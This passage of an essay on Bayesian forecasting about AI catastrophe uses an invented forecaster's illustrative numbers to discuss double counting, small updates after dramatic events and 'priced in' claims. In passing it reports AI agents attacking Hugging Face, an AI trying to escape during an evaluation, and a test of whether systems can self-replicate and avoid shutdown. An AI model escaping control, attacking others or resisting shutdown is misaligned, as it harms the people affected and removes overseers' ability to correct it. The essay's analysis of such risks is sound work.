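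But the resignation mostly follows from the cut. Once a lab has halved its tests, its head of testing is quite likely to leave whatever happens later. Suppose the probability is 60% in futures that end in catastrophe and 50% in the rest, which gives the resignation a ratio of only 1.2 after the cut. The odds become 0.481 × 3 × 1.2, or 1.73 to 1, which is 63%. The cut alone had already raised Ruth's estimate to 59%, so the resignation adds 4 points instead of 22.

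For any two events A and B, the ratio for both together is

[P(A|H) / P(A|not-H)] × [P(B|A and H) / P(B|A and not-H)].

Multiplying 3 by 3 leaves A out of the right-hand bracket, which is legitimate only if A and B are conditionally independent given H and also given not-H. A and B are conditionally independent given Z if P(A and B|Z) = P(A|Z) × P(B|Z), which means that once you know Z, learning B tells you nothing more about A. In an example from Lascarides's lecture slides for the University of Edinburgh, toothache and a tooth that catches the dentist's probe tend to occur together, but only because a cavity causes both. Among patients who have a cavity, those with toothache are no more likely than the others to have a tooth that catches. Programmers call multiplying ratios in this way naive Bayes, "because the independence assumption is often unjustified", as MIT's *Bayes notes* explain.

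Carlsmith's rule about x-fold increases gives a quick check on a run of updates. Since 81% is about two and a half times 32.5%, Ruth should have started with at most about a 40% chance of ever reaching it. But she was 90% sure of a race, and most races would produce a couple of headlines like these, so she should have thought such headlines more than 40% likely. If they are enough to take her to 81%, she is either counting some evidence twice or never believed 32.5%.

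### One race level behind many headlines

Working out how every event bears on every other would be impractical. *Conditional Independence, and Naive Bayes* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a shortcut. Suppose you learn that an unknown thing speaks Chinese. You now expect it to wear clothes, have ten fingers and bleed red, and each of those facts would be evidence for the others. Instead of tracking all these links, you can use each observation to update one probability, that the thing is human, and predict everything else from that. Yudkowsky says the central variable "screens off" the others from one another, because once you know the thing is human, learning that it speaks Chinese doesn't change how strongly you expect it to wear clothes.

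The race level can serve the same purpose for Ruth. She uses each event to revise the probabilities of a mild, strong and extreme race, and works out her estimate of catastrophe only at the end. In her invented incident, a lab lowers a safeguard because a rival did. One such incident raised her estimate to 47.4%, which is the same as multiplying her odds of catastrophe by 1.87. Suppose it happens again at other labs, with the same probability at each race level as before.

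| Incidents | Multiplying the odds of catastrophe by 1.87 each time | Tracking the race level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| 2 | 62.8% | 54.3% |
| 3 | 75.9% | 57.3% |
| 4 | 85.5% | 58.7% |

The right-hand column levels off because Ruth thinks even an extreme race has only a 60% chance of ending in catastrophe, so evidence about the race level can't raise her estimate above that. Only a different kind of evidence could, such as signs that the systems themselves are more dangerous than she thought.

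Even the numbers in the right-hand column probably rise too fast, because a lab that cites a rival's example is copying, and copying is likely at any race level. Suppose that after one incident, the chance of another is 50% in a mild race, 60% in a strong one and 70% in an extreme one. The second incident then raises Ruth's estimate from 47.4% to only 49.2%. Tracking the race level keeps her from double counting evidence because of a shared cause, but she still has to ask whether one event led directly to the next.

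### Alexander's case for small updates

Scott Alexander goes further in his essay *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* (2024). He thinks even a single spectacular event should usually change our beliefs very little. His opening example is the dispute over whether COVID escaped from a laboratory.

Before the pandemic, he supposes, someone was undecided between two theories. On one, lab leaks are common and have a 33% chance of causing a pandemic in any decade. On the other, they are rare and the chance is 10%. The average is 21.5%. If a leak then causes a pandemic, the probability of the "common" theory rises to 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.10), or 76.7%, and the chance of another such pandemic in the next decade is

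0.767 × 33% + 0.233 × 10% = 27.7%.

If the decade passes without one, the probability of the "common" theory falls to 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.90), or 42.7%, and the chance for the next decade is 19.8%. Alexander rounds the two results to 27.5% and 20%. He argues that anyone who would ban dangerous virus research at 27.5% should probably want to ban it at 20% too, so the origin of COVID shouldn't matter much to the decision.

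He recommends estimating in advance how often events of each size will happen, and choosing precautions to match. When a predicted disaster happens, you check that the estimated frequency still looks right and carry on. He thinks the United States should have treated the attacks of 11 September 2001 as the kind of enormous attack that was bound to happen every 50 years or so.

His example of learning too much comes from effective altruism, a movement he belongs to that tries to do good as efficiently as possible. After the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, a donor to the movement, critics told the movement to denounce suspicious chief executives early and insist on strong boards. Then OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and critics said boards should be careful and nobody should accuse a chief executive without firm proof. Someone who learned as much as possible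 from each disaster would swing from one mistake to the opposite one.

Alexander allows several exceptions. You should still send help after a hurricane, even if it doesn't change your view of hurricanes. A dramatic event may remind you to update an old model with years of data you had neglected. It may also show that the model was wrong, for example because an organisation that never used to attack people has started to. Some events, such as finding out that King Charles is a lizard in disguise, are so unlikely on your present view that a single one has to change it. Sometimes the event shows how a particular person behaves. If your spouse cheats at the first opportunity, you shouldn't treat it as one draw from a long series.

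He also thinks that an event that teaches people little can still help them act together. Many people in Hollywood already knew that powerful men abused actresses, and many knew about the producer Harvey Weinstein in particular. The public allegations against him let everyone who wanted change see that the others were ready to act too, so a campaign that would have failed a year earlier could succeed.

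An alarming event at a lab could work the same way. If it persuades companies or governments that others are now willing to accept limits, joint restraint becomes more likely. Ruth could then lower her estimate of the probability of catastrophe after bad news, even if the news itself didn't surprise her.

### How far it applies to the labs

Alexander's rule fits events that happen often and at a known rate. If a few dozen safety researchers leave the leading labs every year, some with a public warning, one more resignation shouldn't change Ruth's beliefs. Similarly, in Alexander's example, one more mass shooting doesn't change what a list of over a hundred shows about who commits them.

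Alexander's lab-leak result depends on the two theories he chose, as a reader pointed out in the comments. Suppose instead that leaks cause a pandemic in either 90% or 10% of decades, and that you give the 90% theory only a one-in-ten chance. Your estimate for the next decade starts at 18%, close to his starting figure, but a single leak-caused pandemic raises it to 50% because the two theories are so far apart. One event should change your estimate more when you are less sure of the underlying rate.

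Forecasters often don't know the rate for AI labs. There are only a few leading companies, and each may decide once how to treat a whole class of cases. Imagine a lab that has promised to delay releases whenever its testers ask. Ruth is 80% sure that it means the promise and would break it in only 5% of costly cases. She gives a 20% chance to its having a standing policy of putting the schedule first, in which case it would break the promise 90% of the time. Her chance of a breach in the next costly case is therefore

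0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 90% = 22%.

If the lab breaks the promise, Ruth's probability that it puts the schedule first rises to 0.18 / 0.22, or 82%. Her probability of a breach next time rises by 53 points, from 22% to 75%. In Alexander's calculation, an event that had seemed almost exactly as likely as this breach raised the chance of a repeat by only about 6 points. Ruth's case is more like his example of the unfaithful spouse than his example of the lab leak. A second breach would raise her probability only from 75% to 89%, because she would already have a good idea of the lab's policy. His advice therefore suits later breaches by the same lab better than the first.

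Alexander's calculation treats the chance per decade as fixed, but several readers objected that a dramatic event can change the chance of the next one. One of them argued that the Columbine school shooting gave later killers a model to copy, while the Port Arthur massacre in Australia led to gun laws, after which mass shootings there fell sharply. Both effects are possible among labs. A company that drops a safeguard makes it easier for the next to do so, while an accident may frighten all of them into stopping. If the race level can change, Ruth also has to give old evidence less weight, because what a lab did in 2023 is weaker evidence about the race in 2026 than about the race in 2023.

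Some readers defended large updates by people who had never thought about an issue. Most of the public had no estimate of how likely lab leaks were before 2020, and one commenter thought that learning about the research should change such a person's view dramatically. Alexander's small update applies to people who already had a considered estimate. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an intermediate case. Its writer had read about AI risk for years and found Yudkowsky's arguments intellectually convincing, but "deep down" doubted that loss of control was plausible within a few years. That changed when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. If that doubt reflected the writer's real estimate, a large update may be justified.

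People also learn from the details of an event, not just from the fact that it happened. One reader compared a lab leak to a plane crash, which may be weak evidence about air safety overall but is still worth investigating because investigators can find a fault to fix. By the same reasoning, a technical report on how a system escaped may justify a larger update than the news that it escaped.

### The report and the event behind it

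Ruth rarely observes a lab directly. She reads reports, so she hears about leaks, resignations and scandals but not about the months when a company ran all its tests on schedule, which reporters have no reason to cover.

Alexander makes a similar point about sexual harassment. If you already believe that about 1,000 people in a community of 10,000 have harassed someone, a news story about one of them gives you almost no new information. One of his readers noted that air crashes are rare enough for the press to report nearly all of them, so you can count the reports to find out how many crashes there were, but assaults are so common that the number of stories depends mainly on how many the public wants to read. Outsiders can compare the old and new text of a lab's published safety policy, so counting reports is a good way to find out how many times the policy changed. Counting reports is less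 reliable for tests that a lab quietly cuts short.

To correct for this, Ruth should ask how likely the *report* was at each race level. Suppose labs cut short 5 safety tests a year in a mild race and 20 in a hard one, and each case has a 10% chance of leaking. The chance of at least one leak in a year is

- mild: 1 − 0.9^5 = 41%
- hard: 1 − 0.9^20 = 88%

Cut tests are four times as common in a hard race as in a mild one, but learning that at least one has leaked has a likelihood ratio of only 2.1, which would raise Ruth's estimate from 35% to about 41%. If journalists and employees are more alert and each case has a 30% chance of leaking, the probability of at least one leak is 83% in a mild race and nearly 100% in a hard one. The ratio drops to 1.2, and learning of a leak would raise her estimate to less than 37%. When leaks are that likely, she should count them, since she would expect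 1.5 in a mild race and 6 in a hard one.

On the same figures, a year without a leak would be very reassuring. It has a 17% chance in a mild race and less than a 0.1% chance in a hard one. But nobody publishes a story about a leak that didn't happen, so a forecaster who waits for headlines will miss this evidence. (She should also check that the silence isn't due to a new confidentiality agreement.)

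A leak may also show that the usual sources of information are unreliable. Another of Alexander's readers imagined a shop owner who thinks thieves take $200 of goods a day, because the evening stock check usually comes up $200 short. One day the owner sees a thief get away with $500 of goods, but the check doesn't show the loss. The owner has learned of one theft, and also that the shop may have been losing far more than $200 a day. Similarly, if only a leak reveals that a test was cut, and the lab's safety report described the testing as complete, Ruth should trust the lab's other reports less.

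Ruth's reading may also be one-sided. On her central figures, the ratios for the four alarming items between 2023 and early 2026, which begin with the quick connection of chatbots to the internet and end with Anthropic's dropped pledge, multiply to 8.6. The ratios for the four later signs of restraint multiply to 0.13. Someone who had heard only the alarming items would rise from 35% to 48%, and someone who had heard only the signs of restraint would fall from 35% to 20%. All eight almost cancel out, leaving Ruth at 36%. These totals cover only the race level, and they overstate the evidence on both sides because some of the events are related. OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's dropped pledge were both responses to pressure from rivals, while OpenAI's pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra came within weeks of each other, during the same series of security problems.

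People who expected a race are likely to read writers who expected one too, and agreement among those writers may add little evidence. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) distinguishes three ways sources can agree without being independent. They may rely on the same evidence, as when five newsletters discuss one resignation letter. They may have talked to each other. Or they may share a background, like two doctors with the same training. Experiments the paper reviews suggest that people often fail to see how redundant reports are when they rest on the same evidence, but people seem to judge the effect of a shared background better.

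Sources that aren't independent shouldn't always be discounted. If you don't know whether a measuring device works, several matching results from it make it less likely that it is producing noise, and this can sometimes be worth more than a result from a second device. A journalist whose earlier leaks about a lab turned out to be accurate may likewise be a better source for the next story than a stranger. Pilditch and colleagues also show that the standard Bayesian tools, which work well for a few sources, break down once the sources form a social network and talk to each other. Ruth therefore can't calculate exactly how much to discount online agreement, but she can trace each story back to where it started. If she finds one letter behind five newsletters, she should count it once, with perhaps a small addition for any writer who checked it independently.

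### Hearing the same argument again

One person can also make the same double-counting mistake alone. Suppose Ruth's estimate has reached 47.4% after a lab lowered a safeguard. She then hears that a lab has delayed its flagship release for safety, which by her earlier figures is eight times as likely in a mild race as in an extreme one. Her estimate should fall to 34%.

But in conversation she answers the good news with "yes, but look at the safeguard", and counts the safeguard again because it still seems important to her. If she multiplies by its probabilities a second time, she ends at 45.6% and concludes that the delay hardly matters. She could answer every new fact with the same incident and finish the year more worried than she began it, even though all the new facts were reassuring. A sceptic who answers every alarming event with the same failed prediction of doom makes the same error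 in the opposite direction.

Once Ruth has taken account of the argument that competition pushes labs to cut corners, hearing other people repeat it, on a podcast for example, gives her no further reason to believe it. If she notices a step that she had missed before, she can reasonably change her estimate, but she is then correcting her old estimate and should make the correction only once.

People need to review their evidence because they forget why they believe things. Ruth can do this safely by starting again from her original 32.5% and counting every event she has learned about once, whether it is evidence for or against. She may then find that a recent discovery explains an older one, so an item that once warranted a ratio of 3 now warrants 1.2.

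## When "already priced in" is a sound answer and when it is an excuse

In an online exchange in 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo used the phrase "priced in" to explain why racing between AI companies hadn't made him more worried. Google DeepMind had apparently begun an enormous project, and many people were experimenting with AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model pursue a goal by itself. He thought this was bad, but he had been sure that the other large companies would notice what was happening "at some point" and begin to race hard.

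Kokotajlo had become more hopeful because of other news. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, had said publicly that they feared a catastrophe. The public and elites had been more receptive than he expected to an open letter on AI risk and to Yudkowsky's podcast interviews. The big labs were saying that superintelligent AI might come soon, might kill everyone and needed regulation. He had feared that companies would insist AI was safe and that governments would believe them until it was too late, which now looked less likely. He still thought a bad outcome was most likely, in which governments pass rules that neither fix the problem nor gain much time.

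The person Kokotajlo was talking to agreed that events had gone better than their own median prediction, but had still become more pessimistic. Much of their hope had rested on futures in which AI progress stalled before reaching human level, or in which people handled the danger unusually well and the labs made serious efforts to avoid a race. Both possibilities had now more or less disappeared. Kokotajlo replied that he had basically decided by 2021 that those futures were very unlikely.

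Both can be right. Neither gave figures for racing, so we can use Ruth's conditional estimates of 35% with a race and 10% without. Someone who gave restraint a 5% chance starts at 33.75% and rises by 1.25 points when the labs race. Someone who gave it a 30% chance starts at 27.5% and rises by 7.5 points.

That explains why the race affected one of them more than the other. To explain why their overall estimates moved in opposite directions, we also need the rest of the year's news. The table describes two invented forecasters who agree on how dangerous each future is but disagree on how likely each one is.

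| Future | Estimate of catastrophe in it | Hopeful forecaster's probability | Gloomy forecaster's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs hold back and governments act early | 5% | 30% | 5% |
| Labs race, but their leaders and the public admit the danger | 40% | 15% | 20% |
| Labs race and few people notice the danger | 50% | 35% | 40% |
| Labs race and persuade governments that there is no danger | 60% | 20% | 35% |

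The hopeful forecaster starts with a 37% estimate of catastrophe and the gloomy one with about 49%. Both then learn that they are in the future where the labs race but people admit the danger. Both estimates move to 40%, a rise of 3 points for the hopeful forecaster and a fall of 9 for the gloomy one. This future is better than the median outcome each had expected. The hopeful forecaster's estimate still rises because it was an average over all the futures, and a 30% chance of a very good one had kept that average low. Ruling out only that very good future would have added almost 14 points to the hopeful forecaster's estimate and only about 2 to the gloomy one's.

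### Five questions to ask

Nobody can look up what Kokotajlo privately believed in 2021. But anyone who calls an event priced in also commits to several other claims, some of which outsiders can often check.

Kokotajlo's dated statement of what he expected is incomplete. None of the companies in *What 2026 looks like* gives up safety for speed, so his claim to have expected hard racing rests largely on his memory. The claim may still be true, but a careful reader would give his earlier probability as a range, and would be slower to accept the same claim from somebody who had published nothing about AI.

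*Did the statement cover the degree and the details of what happened?* By his own account, Kokotajlo expected the corporations to race hard, which covers the direction and much of the degree, but "at some point" leaves the date open. Expecting a race also doesn't mean expecting everything the labs do later. Ruth gave a race a 90% chance, but she gave Anthropic only a 37% chance of dropping its pledge to pause, even if there was a race. She can say the race was already priced in, but saying the same of the dropped pledge would greatly overstate how sure of it she had been.

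*Would the estimate have fallen if the labs had held back, and by how much?* The rise and the fall have to balance, so anyone who states a rise and a probability for the race has also committed herself to a fall:

fall = rise × P(E) / P(not-E)

If racing raises her estimate by one point, restraint should lower it by 4 points if she gave racing an 80% chance, 9 points at 90% and 19 points at 95%. For a given rise, the more confidently someone says she expected the race, the further her estimate should have fallen if the labs had shown restraint.

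Some people find that they would not have changed their forecast at all. A forecaster may believe, as Yudkowsky seems to, that restraint by the leading labs only postpones the disaster. That view is consistent, but "it makes no difference" describes it better than "priced in", and she shouldn't then cite the race as a reason for worry. If she does, she is reasoning like Spee's judges. Carlsmith recalls overhearing someone in 2018 who was worried about AI and willing to grow more concerned because of evidence, but who would take comfort only from "a priori arguments", which don't depend on evidence. The person wasn't speaking carefully, but Carlsmith has noticed the same attitude in others whose theory makes no firm predictions about what happens before the disaster, except the ones they later want credit for.

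Ruth, the forecaster, needn't have imagined a particular day when she would learn that the labs had held back. In *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Demski argues that a test can be good even if the only alternative to "yes" is silence. When he looks around and seriously asks whether he is dreaming, he concludes that he is awake, and he is nearly always right. He hardly ever gets the answer "dreaming", because he doesn't think to ask while asleep. Similarly, Ruth might never get a clear announcement of restraint, but her estimate would still have to fall a little each year that no race appeared.

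*Did the estimate include the consequences of racing, or only its occurrence?* Suppose an engineer was 95% sure in 2021 that the labs would race, and put catastrophe at 5%. She had reached the 5% by thinking about the technical problem, on the unspoken assumption that the labs would take as long as they needed to solve it. So 5% was really her estimate for a world without a race. When somebody asks her in 2023 about a world with one, she says 20%. Her overall estimate in 2021 should therefore have been

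0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 5% = 19.25%.

She had predicted the race correctly but left it out of her estimate. A reader can catch this error by asking for both conditional estimates and checking whether they average to the figure she published. The two-line proof also exposes it, because it caps her estimate after the race at 5% divided by 0.95, or 5.3%, and she now gives 20%.

If the forecaster first stated the estimate after the race had begun, the race is what philosophers call old evidence. Once Martin knows that the labs are racing, his probability for the race, P(E), is 1. For any hypothesis H, P(H|E) is P(H and E) divided by P(E), so it now equals P(H), and the race can no longer raise his estimate of anything. The usual definition of support therefore implies that a known fact can't support a theory, yet the long-known anomaly in Mercury's orbit did count in favour of general relativity.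 Clark Glymour drew attention to this puzzle in 1980. One reply is that we should ask what a person would have believed without the evidence, but that is hard to work out.

Suppose Martin had given a race an even chance but first estimated the probability of catastrophe in 2024, at 35%. He already knew about the race, so the 35% includes it. On his figures, the race was about 1.86 times as likely in futures that end in catastrophe as in the others. If a friend persuades him to update on the race now, he will multiply his odds by 1.86 a second time and end at 50%. He should tell the friend, "It's priced in." But this answer isn't evidence that he expected the race, because someone who was astonished by it in 2023 could have given the same 35% estimate a year later.

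### Two claims

Here is how the questions work on a pair of invented forecasters.

Ingrid wrote in a March 2022 newsletter that there was an 85% chance that at least two leading labs would cut safety tests short by the end of 2025 to keep up with a rival. She put the chance of catastrophe at 30% if they did and 12% if they didn't, or 27.3% overall. She added that for the 30% figure she was assuming the labs would rush their tests but keep any public promise to stop at a danger point. By 2025 she had seen two labs cut tests short for that reason. She raised her estimate to 30% and told her readers that her old estimate had already included most of the danger from racing.

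That claim is sound because the newsletter is dated and specifies how many labs would cut which corner and by when. If they hadn't, her estimate would have fallen by 15.3 points, which balances a rise of 2.7 points at those odds, so her two conditional estimates average to the figure she published. When Anthropic drops its pledge in February 2026, she doesn't call that priced in, because her 30% assumed that labs would keep such promises. She raises her estimate to 35% and explains why.

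Colin gave his first estimate, 40%, on a podcast in early 2025. When Anthropic drops its pledge, he says he has always known the labs would race, so it's all priced in. The only earlier evidence he can produce is a 2021 blog post saying competition "could become a problem". A listener asks whether he would have been less worried if Anthropic had kept the pledge. He says no, because companies keep promises when they lose nothing by it. When OpenAI pauses training in August, he calls it publicity.

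Colin is right not to add the race again, because it began before he stated his 40%. But the dropped pledge came a year after the podcast, so it isn't old evidence for an estimate he gave in 2025, and a "could" in a blog post doesn't show that he expected it. On Ruth's central figures, the dropped pledge raises the probability of catastrophe by 7.3 points and the pause lowers it by 3.6. Colin needn't accept her figures, but he has in effect treated both changes as zero, and he hasn't given a reason that would justify both. If he thinks catastrophe is 40% likely whatever the labs do, he should say so and stop citing their conduct as a reason for his worry.

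The problem with Colin's answer is that nothing the labs did could have changed his mind in either direction. An unchanged estimate isn't enough to fault him, because evidence sometimes does cancel out, and an estimate that never changes even passes the usual statistical test for overreaction.

### Good reasons to move anyway

Some people pass all of these tests and still have good reason to change their estimates when the expected event happens. For example, a householder can budget for a new boiler in November and still be shocked by the size of the bill.

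The most straightforward reason is a new view of what racing leads to. Ruth's 35% was her estimate of the probability of catastrophe given a race, based on what she knew in 2022 about how quickly AI would improve and how long the safety research would take. If she learns in 2026 that the research is going more slowly than she thought, she may have to raise the 35% to 45%. The race itself was still priced in, but she should treat the slower research as separate evidence about its consequences, with its own prior probability.

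*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes several changes of this kind. The writer works for an AI safety organisation and used to put the probability of catastrophe between 5% and 15%, "purely in a kind of emotional vibes way". After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the writer came to see a serious loss of control as the default outcome unless society responds seriously. The post gives at least four reasons for this change, and they should not all be treated alike.

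- The writer had scoffed at the idea that an AI in the middle of an evaluation would decide to get out of the lab. Then something very close to that happened. For this person, it was a real surprise and called for a real update.
- The writer had long distrusted the companies but was amazed by how recklessly OpenAI behaved. This is news about degree.
- The writer had relied on politicians and the public to come down hard on the companies once the danger was plain, and still thinks they might. But the writer had assumed they would have five or ten years, and now takes seriously the possibility that they have between six months and two years. The expected rescue may come too late, which changes what a race leads to.
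- The vividness of the attack had removed what the writer calls "a kind of protective emotional buffer". That is a discovery about the writer's old estimate, and it teaches us nothing further about AI.

The post doesn't give a new percentage, but its writer thinks something will probably push the world off the default path, which suggests a figure somewhat under 50%. If the estimate rose from 10% to 40%, it quadrupled, and under Carlsmith's rule the writer should have given that at most a one-in-four chance of ever happening. Evidence that surprising does sometimes turn up. Still, "emotional vibes" are a poor basis for a number, and it seems likely that much of the rise corrects a mistake in the original 10%.

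Another reason to update on an event you expected is that people often hold all the premises of an argument without drawing the conclusion. Ruth might have believed in 2022 that the labs would race, that racing leaves less time for safety research, and that the researchers would need all the time they could get. If she never put these beliefs together, seeing the race may prompt her to do so. The theorem describes ideal reasoners, who would have drawn the conclusion at once. Ruth isn't one, so she should update when she notices what follows from her beliefs.

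Carlsmith describes this in himself as a split between his head and his gut. He had followed AI closely and explicitly expected language models to improve fast, but the latest ones still surprised him at a gut level. It happened again in April 2023, when researchers put 25 artificial agents into a small simulated town, where they organised a Valentine's Day party. Reading the paper made Carlsmith more inclined to believe that we live in a computer simulation, even though he had agreed months earlier when a friend told him that intelligent agents would soon be living in simulations. He calls the skill of spotting such cases "noticing your non-confusion". When someone's gut reacts to something they already confidently expected, they probably had information that their gut wasn't using.

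He used to take his lack of gut-level alarm as a sign that the arguments for AI risk were weaker than they looked. He now gives it less weight, because gut reactions are a poor guide to things that are still some way off. As Katja Grace points out, the Second World War was abstract in 1935 only in the sense that it hadn't happened yet. A young man who enlists might agree, if asked, that the trenches will be horrible and that some of his friends will die, and still be unprepared for it.

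Becoming frightened doesn't always mean the earlier, calmer view was wrong, though. Carlsmith gives the example of a traveller with a flying phobia, who learns nothing about the plane by boarding it. He says it is a judgment call whether to trust the calm view from a distance or the anxious one from close up. He leans towards trusting his later self, who has more data, especially on matters like superintelligence that are hard to take in from a description. But he accepts that if he one day meets a superhuman AI and finds it less frightening than he expected, he should treat that as evidence too.

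People's gut reactions can also be too weak. When an AI system does something people once thought would be terrifying, they see that their daily lives haven't changed and conclude that this can't have been what they feared. Someone who expected a race between AI labs to feel like an emergency could make the same mistake, and lower her estimate of the probability of a race because life still feels normal.

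### When the old number was wrong

The engineer who left racing out of her 5% has the strongest reason to change her estimate, because it never reflected what she believed. Carlsmith's own 5%, from 2021, had a similar fault. It clashed with his 65% for advanced systems, and it also implied a forecast about his own future worry, since someone at 5% should usually expect later evidence to be reassuring. Carlsmith thinks that, depending on how much he expected the evidence to fluctuate, he perhaps should have considered himself already close to the most worried he would ever reasonably be. He doubts he would have said so if asked.

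His advice for such cases is to say "oops" and adopt the better number. He imagines a sceptic who once put catastrophe at one in five million and now, after some alarming demonstrations, feels that 20% is about right. The sceptic is tempted to settle for much less, on the ground that the demonstrations weren't surprising enough to justify such a leap. They may well not have been. But if the one in five million was never a considered opinion, with considered expectations about later evidence behind it, then there is little point in being consistent with it. (Carlsmith adds that the old self may have been tracking something the new one has forgotten, so it is worth checking before throwing the number away.)

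He gives a sillier example to show that people aren't bound by every number they have stated. Somebody demands the probability that the next president will be a potato. You say one in 10^50, and a second later change it to one in 10^40. Your probability has grown ten billion times larger, and by the rule about x-fold increases you should have been almost certain that it never would. But you made up both numbers under pressure and changed your answer without new evidence, and the rule doesn't apply to numbers like that.

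This freedom is easy to abuse, because a forecaster who can always say that her old number was wrong can justify any change, just as Colin can justify never changing. Stating the correction and the news separately helps. The engineer can write, "I should have said 19% in 2021. Now that the race has started I say 20%." Her readers can then see that the event moved her by about a point and that the other 14 points correct a mistake in her earlier reasoning. They can ask her to explain the mistake, and they can object if she finds the same one next year and adds another 14.

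### Objections that misuse the theorem

A critic will probably tell the engineer that she expected the race and so has no right to update her beliefs at all. This argument depends on a careless version of probability theory. Demski wrote his essay partly because he had used a wrong version of conservation of expected evidence for some time, and thought that the wrong conclusions had spread quite deeply into his other beliefs. Three of the mistakes he describes are relevant here, besides the confusion between the direction of an update and its size.

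One mistake is to judge a piece of reasoning by the broad category it belongs to. Demski argues that we have to apply the theorem to the details of the reasoning. People who trust their own best reasoning are often overconfident, but it doesn't follow that everyone should discount their own conclusions, whatever their particular arguments. "She updated on something she predicted" is also a broad category. It includes both people who panicked at a headline and people like Ingrid, who had a specific reason to think that one part of the news was worse than she had allowed for.

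Another is to ignore an argument because of who is making it. Demski once believed that when somebody argues for a fixed conclusion, listeners should disregard their evidence and consider only how they came to hold that conclusion. He gave this up because it would mean ignoring a valid mathematical proof if the mathematician had never looked for a disproof. His better rule is to work out how convincing a case you would expect from this person, given that they are picking their evidence, and then update on how the actual case differs. Suppose a campaigner against the labs publishes the ten worst things they did each year. You would expect such a list in any year, so its existence shouldn't change your view. You should become more worried if this year's tenth item is worse than last year's first, and less worried if the list is padded with trivial complaints, even though every item is a criticism.

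An investor in a lab may say the race was "already priced in" to keep the public calm, and a veteran pessimist may say it to get credit for having been right. Both would say it whether or not it was true, so their saying it is very weak evidence that they expected the race. Numerical forecasts they wrote down in 2021 would be much stronger evidence.

Finally, people can have good grounds for a belief without being able to put them into words. A speaker who fails to back up a claim usually loses an ordinary argument, but Demski thinks conversations go better when everybody recognises that such grounds can exist. A researcher who has worked inside a lab for five years may find that an event she fully expected has left her much more worried, and she may need months to work out why. It would be a mistake to dismiss her at once because she can't produce three numbers.

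You can let people make claims they can't justify without taking every claim seriously, and Demski would extend real trust only where a good deal of trust already exists. Ingrid's readers have her 2022 newsletter and have seen her say which events she had counted and which she hadn't. If she one day tells them that her estimate has gone up and she can't yet explain it properly, they have some reason to listen, while Colin's listeners would have much less if he said the same.

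## Writing down updates in advance and checking them afterwards

A forecaster can avoid most arguments about what she had already accounted for by writing her numbers down before the next event. For each thing a lab might do, she records how likely she thinks it is, the probability she would give to catastrophe if it happened, and the probability she would give if it didn't. The average of the last two, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must equal the probability she gives to catastrophe today. If it doesn't, she can look for the mistake before any news arrives.

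### Four questions for 2027

Suppose it is December 2026 and Ruth's estimate stands at 36%, where the events of the past four years left it. She writes four questions about the leading labs, by which she means OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All four resolve on 31 December 2027. (The figures are illustrative, as before.)

| What happens in 2027 | Probability | Estimate if yes | Estimate if no | Weighted average |
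|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leading lab relaxes a safeguard and gives a competitor's conduct as the reason | 20% | 44% | 34% | 36% |
| A leading lab pauses training of its most capable models for at least 30 days, with no incident as the cause | 25% | 30% | 38% | 36% |
| OpenAI still has outside evaluators working inside the company at the end of the year | 70% | 34.5% | 39.5% | 36% |
| A leading lab releases a model after an outside evaluator has publicly advised against it | 40% | 50% | 36% | 41.6% |

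Ruth also has to decide in advance how she will settle hard cases. As evidence of the pause, she will accept a company's own announcement or a securities filing, but she won't count a delay that the company blames on a chip shortage. Without such rules, she could choose in 2027 whichever interpretation suited her opinion at the time.

The bottom row is inconsistent because Ruth planned to become more worried after bad news but no less worried after good news. She reasoned that a lab ignoring an evaluator would alarm her, but that if no lab did so, nothing would have changed and she would stay at 36%.

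The arithmetic shows that at least one number is wrong, but not which one. If she keeps 40% and 50%, her estimate after a year without such a release would have to be (36 − 0.4 × 50) / 0.6, or 26.7%, and she doesn't believe one clean year would reassure her that much. She could instead raise today's estimate to 41.6%, but the other three rows, which she had thought about more carefully, would no longer be consistent with it. So she revises the first two numbers. She cuts the 40% to 25% because evaluators seldom publish their advice before a release. She lowers the 50% to 45% because she had been picturing a model that had tried to escape, and most disputes would be over something milder. The estimate for a clean year becomes (36 − 0.25 × 45) / 0.75, or 33%, which she can accept.

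Anyone can get the last number by subtraction, and the row will then always add up, so the real check is whether she believes the result. Sometimes nobody could believe it. For example, a person at 5% who gives an event a 50% chance, and would go to 20% if it happened, has committed himself to −10% if it doesn't.

The questions also overlap. A lab under enough pressure to copy a rival's lower standards may also ignore an evaluator, so Ruth shouldn't plan to add 8 points for the first and 9 for the second. She can write down estimates for the combinations:

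| Relaxed safeguard | Release against advice | Probability | Estimate of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 10% | 48% |
| Yes | No | 10% | 40% |
| No | Yes | 15% | 43% |
| No | No | 65% | 31.9% |

These figures reproduce both single-question rows and still average to 36%. If both events happen, her estimate rises by 12 points rather than 17.

### What happened when forecasters tried it

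The Forecasting Research Institute has run two projects that asked for numbers like Ruth's. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the first, from April and May 2023. It recruited 11 experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned expert for 31. The concerned group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the concerned experts lowered their estimates, and three of those said they did so because AI risk had started getting attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

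Rosenberg and colleagues asked the participants to look for cruxes, which are questions, mostly resolving by 2030, whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations more than theory, while the concerned participants would be reassured if the answer was no. But for a typical pair of opponents whose estimates were 22.7 percentage points apart, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap only to about 21.5 points, a reduction of roughly 5%.

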